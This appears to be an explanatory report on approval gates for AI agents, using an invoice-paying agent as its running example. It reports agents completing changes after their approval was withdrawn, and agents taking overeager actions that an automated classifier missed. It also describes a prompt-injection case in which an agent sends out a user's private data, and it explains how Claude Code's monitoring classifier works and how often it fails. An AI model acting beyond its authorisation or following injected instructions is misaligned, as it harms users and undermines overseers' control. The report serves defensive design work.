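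The systems also rarely identified impossible goals. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems identified this in 32 of 360 attempts (9%). Online, most of the other attempts ended with an action that couldn't be carried out. If an invoice agent behaves similarly, a manager who approves an impossible goal should expect the agent to attempt it rather than report that it can't be done.

The percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0) are well behind current ones and weren't trained for long reasoning. Only the agent's own actions changed anything in these tasks, so online planning had none of its usual advantage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fixed plans work better when suppliers and banks change things during a run.

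Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator, separate from the model, that intercepts any action with unmet preconditions before it runs, so the agent doesn't have to remember to check them. For the invoice agent, that validator could use the action table from the plan check to block any payment without a matching purchase order, including one that appeared in no earlier plan.

### Tying an approval to the exact action

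When an agent can change its plan, an approval is most reliable if it applies to one exact action. Many products approve actions less precisely. Wang and colleagues found that LangChain, ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of mcp-guardian tie each approval to the tool the agent calls, not to the literal command.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates the difference between approving a tool and approving an exact message with a user, Alice, whose agent can send messages. She approves one use of the sending tool, intending it for her reply. The agent then follows an injected instruction and uses the tool to send out her private data. This uses up the approval, so the monitoring software blocks her real reply. If Alice approves the exact reply instead, the injected call can go through only if it sends that same reply.

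To bind an approval in this way, the harness records the tool and every argument when the person decides, then compares them with the request just before the action runs. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, has the approver sign a record for a single action, such as one transfer of one amount to one recipient. The record contains a hash, a short code computed from the action's details that changes if any of them changes. It also identifies who initiated the action and which policy applies, and includes an expiry time and a single-use number.

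Comparing the arguments isn't always enough, because the facts behind them can change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the screen had hidden. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, a user approved a command that ran a script, and the product later ran the command after the script's contents had changed. The command itself was identical, so comparing commands would not have caught the change.

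Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking five things at the moment an action takes effect. Applied to the payment of invoice 17, they give a list of changes that void the manager's approval:

| What must hold at submission | What voids the approval |
|---|---|
| The approval is still in force | The manager withdraws it, it expires, or the agent has already used it |
| The facts behind it are current | The supplier's bank details or the purchase order change |
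| Earlier steps are complete | The comparison of invoice and order fails or never finishes |
| The request is the approved one | The supplier, amount, currency or account differs |
| This part of the run may still proceed | Someone cancels the run, or a new plan replaces these steps |

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose the manager approves a payment under version 7 of a supplier's record. The record changes to version 8, and the manager approves the payment again, then withdraws that second approval. A careless checker could combine the first approval, which is still in force, with the evidence that version 8 is current. Both are genuine, but no approval in force covers a payment under version 8.

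The check and the effect also have to happen in one indivisible step, or the account can change between them. LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands toolkit both run an approved call without rechecking whether outside facts have changed. OpenAI's toolkit looks up the decision at execution and compares the call's arguments with the approved ones, which catches a change in the request but not in the facts behind it.

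### How long an approval should last

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, recommends an explicit time limit, such as five minutes. He adds that a material change to the supplier, destination, total or payment instructions should void the approval even within that time.

A five-minute limit would be too short for the invoice run if the manager approved all 40 payments at the start. At 30 seconds per invoice, the agent would submit ten payments before the approvals expired, and the other 30 would need new approvals. A 25-minute limit would cover the whole run but leave more time for the facts to change. Approving each payment shortly before submission allows a short limit, but the agent has to ask the manager more often.

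Expiry matters more when one system stores approvals and another makes payments. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a reservation that works once and only for the exact action approved. If the manager then withdraws the approval, the withdrawal may not reach the payment system, and the reservation stays usable until it expires. A withdrawn approval can therefore remain usable for no longer than the reservation's time limit, apart from small differences between the two systems' clocks.

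Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that agents often don't notice such changes themselves. He gave five models tasks with a clear instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. When the models received no signal of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the now unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. Claude Fable 5 did so in 17 of 22, not counting runs that its provider's safety filter refused.

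The agents could not see some of these changes. They could have found 14 others with their tools for reading records, but GPT still completed 8 of those runs without authority, and Sonnet completed 9.

When the service told the agent about the change, the totals fell sharply, to 1 for GPT and 0 for Sonnet and Fable. They fell less for two smaller models, from 34 to 10 for Gemma 4 31B and from 26 to 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen improved less mostly because it often sent the change before any notice could arrive. A tool for looking up the approval's status was less dependable because it worked only if the agent used it. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs and made 2 unauthorised changes, while Sonnet used it in 12 and made 22.

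A company should therefore notify the agent of changes and also check the approval at the point of payment. In these experiments, a protected service blocked every unauthorised change, but this result was guaranteed because the service applied the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used for scoring. A refusal doesn't have to waste the agent's work. In a separate experiment, agents wrote and tested software fixes, then lost permission to publish them to the live system. In 11 of 12 runs, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to a test system instead, as their instructions allowed.

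### When a supplier's bank details change after approval

Suppose invoice 17 is for 2,000 euros and comes from one of the three suppliers whose bank details the agent also changes. The manager approves the payment at 10:00, when the register shows an account ending in 4471. The agent changes the account in the register to one ending in 9026 at 10:04 and submits the payment at 10:08.

If the approval covers only the payment tool, it allows any payment, including this one. If it covers the supplier and the amount, the result depends on where the account number comes from. Many payment systems look it up in the register when the payment is submitted. In that case, the agent's request would match the manager's approval exactly, but the money would go to the new account.

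Including the account number in the approval prevents this, because the approval then doesn't cover a payment to 9026. But it still covers a payment to 4471, and the supplier may have closed that account. The approval should therefore also record the version of the supplier's entry in the register. After the change at 10:04, the software would block a payment to either account and request the manager's approval again, this time showing both account numbers.

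The software can't verify that the new account belongs to the supplier. The manager could check by calling the supplier on a phone number the company had before the change.

This protection works only because the bank details changed after the approval. If the agent had updated the register at 9:55, the manager would have seen only the account ending in 9026 at 10:00, and the payment would have matched the approval. Binding ensures that the agent makes the payment the manager approved, even if the approval was a mistake, so the change of bank details needs a separate decision.

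### Releasing a few steps at a time

If a long plan is approved all at once, a single change can void many decisions. If the agent has to replan at invoice 17 and the new plan voids the old approval, the manager has to decide again on 24 payments. With *rolling approval*, a person or an automated gate checks and releases only the next few steps, and the agent must return for the next release.

Suppose the manager releases five invoices at a time, after the agent has filled in the amounts and accounts. A change at invoice 17 then affects at most four released payments, 17 to 20. If each invoice has a 98% chance of going as planned, a batch of five has a 90% chance, compared with 45% for all 40. The manager makes eight decisions instead of one, but each is based on current information and covers payments the agent is about to make.

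Problems that span several releases are harder to see, such as when two invoices for the same delivery are in different batches. The agent could also spend the day's budget on early batches and have nothing left for an urgent bill in the last one. The gate should therefore keep a running total and a list of paid invoices, and after each release it should check whether the rest of the plan is still possible.

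Shrestha and colleagues use a check of this last kind for steps an agent adds during execution. If the agent lacks an input, such as the coordinates of Nice, it can propose up to four supporting actions before the next planned one. Software accepts the proposal only if the new actions, followed by the rest of the plan, are valid from the current state. The additions can't change the number or order of the actions that deliver what the user asked for. A similar rule in a payment system could let the agent add another search for a purchase order without asking, but never another payment.

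The check doesn't test whether an added step is necessary, so it would pass a pointless second lookup for Paris. Another check tests whether a call concerned the right city or person, but it runs only after the call, which is too late for a payment. Shrestha and colleagues report that their system beat a standard tool-using agent by up to 28.9 percentage points on four benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure how well agents complete requests, not how many harmful steps the checks would stop.

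### Rules that apply to every action

Some limits should hold whatever the plan is, and software can enforce these without asking anyone. One method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and will try harmful actions unless something prevents it. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a *shield* for such programs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer specifies what must never happen, and the shield uses a model of the environment to work out a set $W$ of safe states. In state $s$, it permits the actions

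$$\{\, a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ is in } W \,\}.$$

Every state in $W$ must have at least one permitted action, or the system could reach a state that is still safe but has no safe way forward.

Suppose the company limits its payments to 100,000 euros a day. If the agent has already paid out $S$ euros today, the software permits a further payment of $x$ euros only if

$$S + x \leq 100{,}000.$$

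A state is safe if $S$ is at or below the limit, and the agent is always allowed to make no payment. If all 40 invoices are for 2,000 euros, the run totals 80,000 euros and the limit doesn't block any payments.

Now suppose a forged invoice for 25,000 euros comes first. The software permits it because the total is still low. It also permits the next 37 genuine payments, which bring the total to 99,000 euros, and then blocks the last three. The limit caps the company's possible loss for the day, but it blocks genuine payments after the forged one has gone through.

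The set $W$ is more useful when the company has to plan ahead. Suppose it must also pay a tax bill of 15,000 euros that afternoon. If the agent has already spent 90,000 euros, it is still within the limit, but paying the tax would exceed it. A shield that accounts for the tax bill would cap other payments at 85,000 euros until the tax is paid.

The running total also has to be right when payments overlap. If the agent has spent 98,000 euros and submits two payments of 2,000 euros at the same moment, each can appear to fit within the limit even though together they exceed it. The software should reserve the first amount before it checks the second.

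For agents built on language models, *AgentSpec* (2025) lets developers write such rules directly. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the invoice agent could run whenever the agent requests a payment, check whether the total would exceed 100,000 euros and, if so, stop the agent or ask the manager. It would apply both to payments in the original plan and to any the agent had just added. Unlike a shield, such a rule doesn't work out an action's later consequences, so whoever writes it would have to anticipate the tax bill and set the lower limit by hand.

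Rules can leave unclear cases to the user. In *ClawGuard* (2026), the software checks each tool call against general rules and rules for the current task, and queues unclear calls for the user. If the user rejects a call or doesn't answer in time, the software blocks it and records the event.

A rule can use only facts that the software has and conditions that someone can write down precisely. "Pay only accounts in the supplier register" is easy to enforce, unlike "pay only honest suppliers". The software can compare an invoice with a purchase order, but that won't establish whether the 12 chairs arrived if neither record shows it. A limit also doesn't make the agent useful, since an agent that pays nobody stays within it.

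Santos-Grueiro proved that his checks permit only actions that meet the written policy. The proof doesn't cover important facts that even a precise policy can omit, or actions that reach the outside world without going through the checks. For example, a limit in the payment tool won't stop payments the agent makes through the bank's website.

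## Which actions should wait for a person?

Rules in software leave some decisions to people, such as whether a new bank account belongs to a supplier. But a manager who must approve all 243 actions in the invoice run will soon stop reading them. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a developer guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that people rubber-stamp approvals when every action is sent to them, and that the agent has no limits if none are.

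A company can decide which actions should wait for a person by considering whether anyone can undo the effect, how far the effect reaches, whether the user really authorised the action, and whether a reviewer can see enough to judge it.

### Undoing, reach, authority and visibility

An action that is easy to undo rarely needs to wait. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Changes that trigger an obligation, such as a contract or a sale, are also hard to reverse.

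Companies can misjudge whether an action is reversible. IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells business automation, lets an agent handle password resets and access requests for Dayos staff without an engineer, because the company considers these actions fully reversible. An administrator can later withdraw someone's access to a folder, but that person may already have read what was in it.

Reach is how many people, accounts and systems a mistake affects. A payment to the wrong account loses one payment, but a wrong account number in the supplier register misdirects every later payment to that supplier until someone notices. Reach can also grow after a company has assessed it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent with broad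 access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments, because the company checked the agent's permissions only once, at deployment.

An agent can also have permission to do something its user has no authority to request. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security patches can write to every file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't among the staff allowed to delete them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.

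In the invoice run, the manager asked for changes to three suppliers' bank details. But if the new account numbers come from letters or emails, the manager has authorised the update without choosing the numbers, which is another reason for a person to decide on them separately.

The remaining criterion is whether the reviewer can tell a good action from a bad one. A reviewer who can't adds delay without making the agent safer. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and its possible consequences, then highlighting the main points for the reviewer. IMDA also wants short requests instead of long logs, but warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. The approval screen for a payment should therefore start with facts the software has fetched itself, such as the register entry and the purchase order, and show the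 agent's explanation below them.

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. This helps users who can't read the commands, although they then have to trust the explanation. If nobody available can judge an action, the company should find a better-qualified reviewer or not give the agent that tool.

### Moving the commit point

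Human approval belongs just before the commit point, when the facts are most current and the company can still prevent the effect. Designers have some freedom to move the commit point, which often takes less work than adding reviews.

An agent can prepare a draft for a person to edit and approve. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described an early example, a scheduling assistant called LookOut, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read an email, looked for the date of a meeting, opened the user's calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and save. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed a likely week instead of guessing. When LookOut made a mistake, the user therefore had to do little more than correct it.

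Having an agent write a draft for a person to approve also suits more serious decisions. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to read tax submissions, company reports and other documents and to draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. IMDA says the agents can't start work outside predefined workflows or make decisions about clients, and that designated staff approve the memo.

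A *dry run* goes through the actions without letting them take effect, and lists what would have changed. For the invoice run, the list could show all 40 payments, the account for each, and the balance left in the company's bank account. The simulation of the Perseverance drives served the same purpose. A dry run relies on the facts at the time, which can change, so the software still has to check them again at submission. Every tool also has to support the dry-run setting. If the email tool doesn't, it will notify 40 suppliers of payments that were never made.

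In a *batch*, the agent collects several actions and submits them together. A single file of 40 payments has one commit point instead of 40, and the manager can see the total before any money moves. But all the payments have to wait for the slowest invoice, and nobody can stop them halfway.

The commit point can also come after submission. If the bank holds payments until 5 p.m. and lets the company cancel them before then, an afternoon review can still prevent a loss. The software has to cancel any payment that is still unapproved shortly before the deadline, because otherwise the bank will send it as if someone had approved it.

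### When a review is worth its cost

The criteria identify actions that might need review, but they don't show when the review is worth the time. The following rule is a simple one derived for this purpose, not an established standard. It compares the expected value of an action with and without a gate, using these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the action is harmful | 0.2% |
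| $r$ | Chance that the reviewer notices a harmful action | 0.9 or 0.136 |
| $L$ | Loss if a harmful action goes through | 20,000 dollars |
| $c + d$ | Cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of delay | 8 dollars |
| $f$ | Chance that the reviewer refuses a good action | 0 |
| $V$ | Value of a good action | Not needed if $f = 0$ |

Without a gate, the action's expected value is

$$(1-p)V - pL.$$

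With a gate, only a fraction $1-r$ of harmful actions gets through, but so does only a fraction $1-f$ of good ones, and the company pays for the review:

$$(1-p)(1-f)V - p(1-r)L - c - d.$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the gate is worthwhile when

$$p\,r\,L > c + d + (1-p)\,f\,V.$$

The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents. The right side is the loss it causes, including the loss from good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

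Take a single payment of 20,000 dollars, ten times the size of the invoices in the run. With the values in the table, a reviewer who notices 90% of harmful payments prevents an expected loss of

$$0.002 \times 0.9 \times 20{,}000 = 36 \text{ dollars}$$

for 8 dollars, so the gate pays. A reviewer who notices only 13.6% prevents a loss of 5.44 dollars at the same cost, so it doesn't. The reviewer has to notice at least 20% for the gate to break even, and a company should measure that rate instead of assuming that its staff will reach it.

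Wrong refusals can also make a good reviewer too expensive. Suppose refusing a genuine payment costs the company 500 dollars because it loses a discount for paying early. If the reviewer refuses 2% of genuine payments, the cost of the gate rises from 8 to about 18 dollars, which is still less than 36. At 6%, the cost rises to about 38 dollars, and the gate no longer saves money.

If a gate fails this test, the action may still be too risky to run without one. The unreviewed payment carries an expected loss of 40 dollars, so if leaving it to the agent saves less than that, a person should make the payment instead. At Dayos, people handle production deployments and security changes, which make up about 10% of its IT tickets, and the agent doesn't carry them out even with approval.

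The rule also gives a payment limit above which review is worthwhile. If $f = 0$, that limit is

$$L = \frac{c+d}{p\,r},$$

or about 4,400 dollars for the reviewer who notices 90% and 29,400 dollars for the one who notices 13.6%. Many companies set such limits by habit, and this calculation shows how much they depend on the quality of the review.

Of these quantities, $p$ is the hardest to know. Even if the last 500 payments were all fine, the true rate of harmful ones could be as high as about 0.6%, using the usual 95% bound, and a good review would then be worth 108 dollars instead of 36. Forgers who learn that payments under 4,400 dollars go unreviewed will send invoices for 4,000. A company should set a lower limit if a single loss could ruin it, because an expected value counts one loss of 20,000 dollars the same as ten of 2,000.

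### Horvitz's rule for when software should ask

LookOut faced a similar choice in 1999. It could do nothing, ask the user whether to schedule a meeting, or go ahead. From the text of the email, it estimated the probability that the user wanted its help. Horvitz writes this as $p(G|E)$, the probability of the goal $G$ given the evidence $E$. If $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting when the user has that goal, and $u(A,\neg G)$ the value of acting when the user doesn't, the expected value of acting is

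$$p(G|E)\,u(A,G) + [1 - p(G|E)]\,u(A,\neg G).$$

The values of asking and doing nothing also depend on whether the user wants help, and LookOut picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.85 if they do and 0.65 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 if they do and 0.8 if not. LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and about 81%, and act when it is higher. These thresholds change with the situation. For example, an unwanted window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be surer before it acts.

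Horvitz's calculation and the rule for gates both weigh an interruption against a mistake. LookOut asked users about their own wishes, which they could be expected to know. But the rule for gates needs $r$ and $f$ because a manager who approves a payment has to detect whether something is wrong with it, and may fail.

LookOut could also safely make the estimate itself, because a wrong guess only opened a calendar. An invoice agent shouldn't, because a forged invoice could mislead it into treating the payment as safe. The six agencies recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. AWS recommends keeping the decision away from any language model that has read the untrusted material, because the material could mislead that model too. It recommends fixed rules instead, which can consider the type of action and signals such as an unusual time of day.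 Horvitz also let users set the thresholds directly. A company can do the calculation once for each type of action and write the result into the harness.

### Sorting the 243 actions

Applied to the invoice run, the criteria and the rule lead to three kinds of treatment:

| Actions | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice, find the order, compare, draft the payment | 160 | Run freely |
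| Email the supplier | 40 | One decision for the whole batch |
| Submit the payment | 40 | Each waits for a person |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 3 | Each waits for a person, before any payment to that supplier |

The 160 actions that run without approval are safe only because the agent needs approval to send out anything it has read. If it could also post to a website without approval, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it publish the supplier register.

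For the emails, the main risk is an error that they all share, such as a wrong company name in the template. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such an error and each wrong email costs 20 euros to correct. The possible loss across all 40 emails is 800 euros, and a reviewer who would notice the error 90% of the time prevents an expected loss of 14.40 euros by checking the batch once. Reviewing each email separately would take 40 times as much effort and find little more. The agent therefore holds the emails until the payments have gone out, and the manager releases them together. The harness should lock the recipients and the wording so that no email can contain other suppliers' data.

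A change to bank details should clearly wait for a person. If ten payments of 2,000 euros go to a wrong account before anyone notices, the loss is 20,000 euros, so the calculation is the same as for the large payment above.

The 40 ordinary payments are a closer call. With the same chance of harm and the same good reviewer, checking one payment of 2,000 euros is worth only

$$0.002 \times 0.9 \times 2{,}000 = 3.60 \text{ euros}.$$

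A review that costs 8 euros wouldn't be worthwhile if only 0.2% of payments are harmful. The payments should wait only if the company can make the decision cheaper or has reason to think that the rate is at least 0.44%, or about one in 225. Rolling approval in groups of five would make each decision cheaper, because the manager would still decide on each payment but the agent would interrupt him eight times instead of 40.

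AWS's stricter baseline lets read-only operations proceed, but requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external communications. All 83 actions with outside effects would need approval, including the 40 emails. This default is sensible for an agent that writes each email freely, but it wastes reviewers' attention on emails that differ only in the name and the amount.

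### What governments recommend

The six agencies, which include the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They recommend that people be able to monitor and interrupt the agent while it works, approve decision-making steps, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. They want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact ones, such as system resets, connections that send data out of the network, and the deletion of critical records.

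The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Leaving moderate-stakes approvals to agents saves people's time, but agents that run on the same model may all miss the same forged invoice. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is more cautious than these tiers suggest. A company whose agent pays suppliers has arguably already gone beyond that advice, however good its approval gates are.

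Singapore's framework is more flexible. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour, and lets users add their own. However, its description of autonomy levels also allows for an agent that asks only about payments above a predefined amount. The framework doesn't explain how to choose that amount, but the rule for gates is one way to do so.

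The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its provision on human oversight is less specific about approvals. That provision, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires oversight of high-risk AI systems to match their risks, autonomy and context of use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems and doing too little about design and context as causes of the bias. If an approval screen hides the account number, for example, a warning in the manual won't help the manager much.

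Article 14 strictly requires human confirmation before an action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published nine days earlier, postponed them. According to the law firm Garrigues, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. It would cover an agent that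 ranks job applicants, but probably not one that only pays suppliers.

### Harm built from harmless steps

Sorting actions by risk can miss harm caused by several actions that are harmless on their own. The six agencies warn that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and that small errors can then grow into large problems. Reading inventory and recording a number both look safe, but in IMDA's example an agent invents the inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little.

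People can also exploit this weakness. If only payments above 4,400 dollars need review, a forger can avoid it by splitting a 20,000-dollar fraud into five invoices of 4,000 dollars each. If the limit is lowered, he can split the fraud into more, smaller invoices.

A person can limit the total amount an agent transfers without having to approve each small decision. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, according to IMDA's case study, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and the maximum combined bank transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

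If the software checks a limit payment by payment, an early forged invoice can still pass, as it did under the daily limit. Checking the batch total before paying any invoice avoids this. Suppose the genuine invoices total 80,000 euros and the manager sets a limit of 84,000 euros for the run. A forged invoice for 25,000 euros raises the total to 105,000 euros, so the software stops the batch before any money moves. A limit on totals therefore works best when the software can apply it before the first commit point.

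The overall limit wouldn't catch a forger who replaces the account number on a genuine invoice, because the total stays the same. It also wouldn't catch the five smaller invoices if the margin were large enough to cover them. The company also needs a limit for each recipient. For example, the software could add up all payments to one account and ask the manager for approval once the total exceeds 4,400 dollars, though a forger with five accounts could still get around that.

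Review at stages can catch some of what remains, because a person sees the combined result of many small steps. X0PA, a recruitment software company among IMDA's cases, has people decide on the shortlist and the final selection and leaves steps in between to its agents. The invoice manager could similarly review the full list of payments before the agent submits any. He would notice two suppliers with the same account number, or five new suppliers in one week, more easily than if he saw one payment at a time. If he then also approves the individual payments, he can concentrate on whether anything has changed since he reviewed the list.

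Harm that builds up across several runs is even harder to see. Suppose the comparison with the purchase order tolerates small differences, and suppliers overcharge by 1% each time. The company loses 800 euros per run, or 41,600 euros a year if it runs the agent weekly, and every payment stays within its limits. To find the loss, someone has to compare the whole year's orders with its payments.

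## How reliably do people and automated checks catch a bad action?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated gate would replace most requests to run single actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex and look harder at plans. The reflex is a symptom of *approval fatigue*, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them.

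Neither figure measures how many bad actions people catch. With $p$, $r$ and $f$ from the rule for gates (the chance of harm, the catch rate and the rate of wrong refusals), the share of requests that a reviewer rejects is

$$p\,r + (1-p)\,f.$$

A 97% approval rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users catch. If 0.2% of individual actions are harmful, a user who catches all of them and refuses 2.8% of the good ones rejects about 3% of requests, the same as a user who catches none and refuses 3% of the good ones. A 97% approval rate would also be expected if nearly all the actions are fine, and Anthropic thinks most of them probably are.

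The 39% is just as hard to interpret. A developer may reject a plan because it contains a mistake, because she prefers another method, or because reading it made her realise she wanted something else. Still, the figure shows that users are willing to refuse when a screen shows them something they can disagree with.

Many users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

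### One dangerous command for each tester

To measure detection, someone has to know in advance which actions are bad. Anthropic paid a research vendor to run such a test with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

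The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

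A company that ran a command only if both checks allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than with the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too, so a second check can add much less than its own catch rate suggests.

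People also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not be the only cause, because testers who approve everything unread reach the fiftieth request sooner and may be overrepresented in the late results. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Cutting the number of requests should help, but on these figures reviewers would still miss most dangerous commands.

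The figures are a strong argument against asking the manager to approve every action the invoice agent takes. He would get 243 requests, 193 of them after the first 50. If he caught 17% of bad actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, his average would be only about 7%. If the agent asked only about the 40 payments and three bank changes, he would get 43 requests, too few to reach the point where his catch rate drops.

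The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where a bad command wouldn't harm them, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than they do at work, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused. With so many testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty is about the setting.

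### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A language model graded each session on how severe the harm was, on a ten-point scale, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. Actions scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated gate.

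This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own group. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which could explain why they saw more harm. Sessions with the automated gate may also be longer, which would give them more chances to go wrong and make the gate look worse than it is.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. If 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones were harmful, that would be 63 and 72 sessions. The automated gate would have the lower percentage but nine more harmful sessions. These totals are invented because Anthropic doesn't give the real ones. Still, the comparison shows that serious harm happened in sessions where a person was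 supposed to be approving actions.

### How Claude Code's automated gate decides

Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier, because allow rules let them through first. These rules cover actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has narrowly permitted. Very broad permissions, such as one for any Python script, don't apply in auto mode, since they would exempt the riskiest commands from the check. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

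The classifier is a language model that checks each action once or twice. On the first pass, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs unless the classifier blocks it, in which case the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides. Most actions need only the first pass, which keeps the check fast and its compute use low.

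On both passes, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain prompt injection. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of actions that went too far. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

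The classifier compares the action with more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or turning off logging. It also decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it would serve the user's goal.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the program ends instead. Since the August version, the classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

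When the agent hands work to a second agent, the classifier checks the task first and can refuse it. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, but then it can only attach a warning.

A similar gate for the invoice agent would receive the manager's request for 40 payments, so it could flag a forty-first. It couldn't check whether the account ending in 9026 belongs to the supplier, because it would have access to neither the invoice nor the register.

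### What the gate blocks and misses

Anthropic's results from March 2026 include both kinds of error:

| Test set | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
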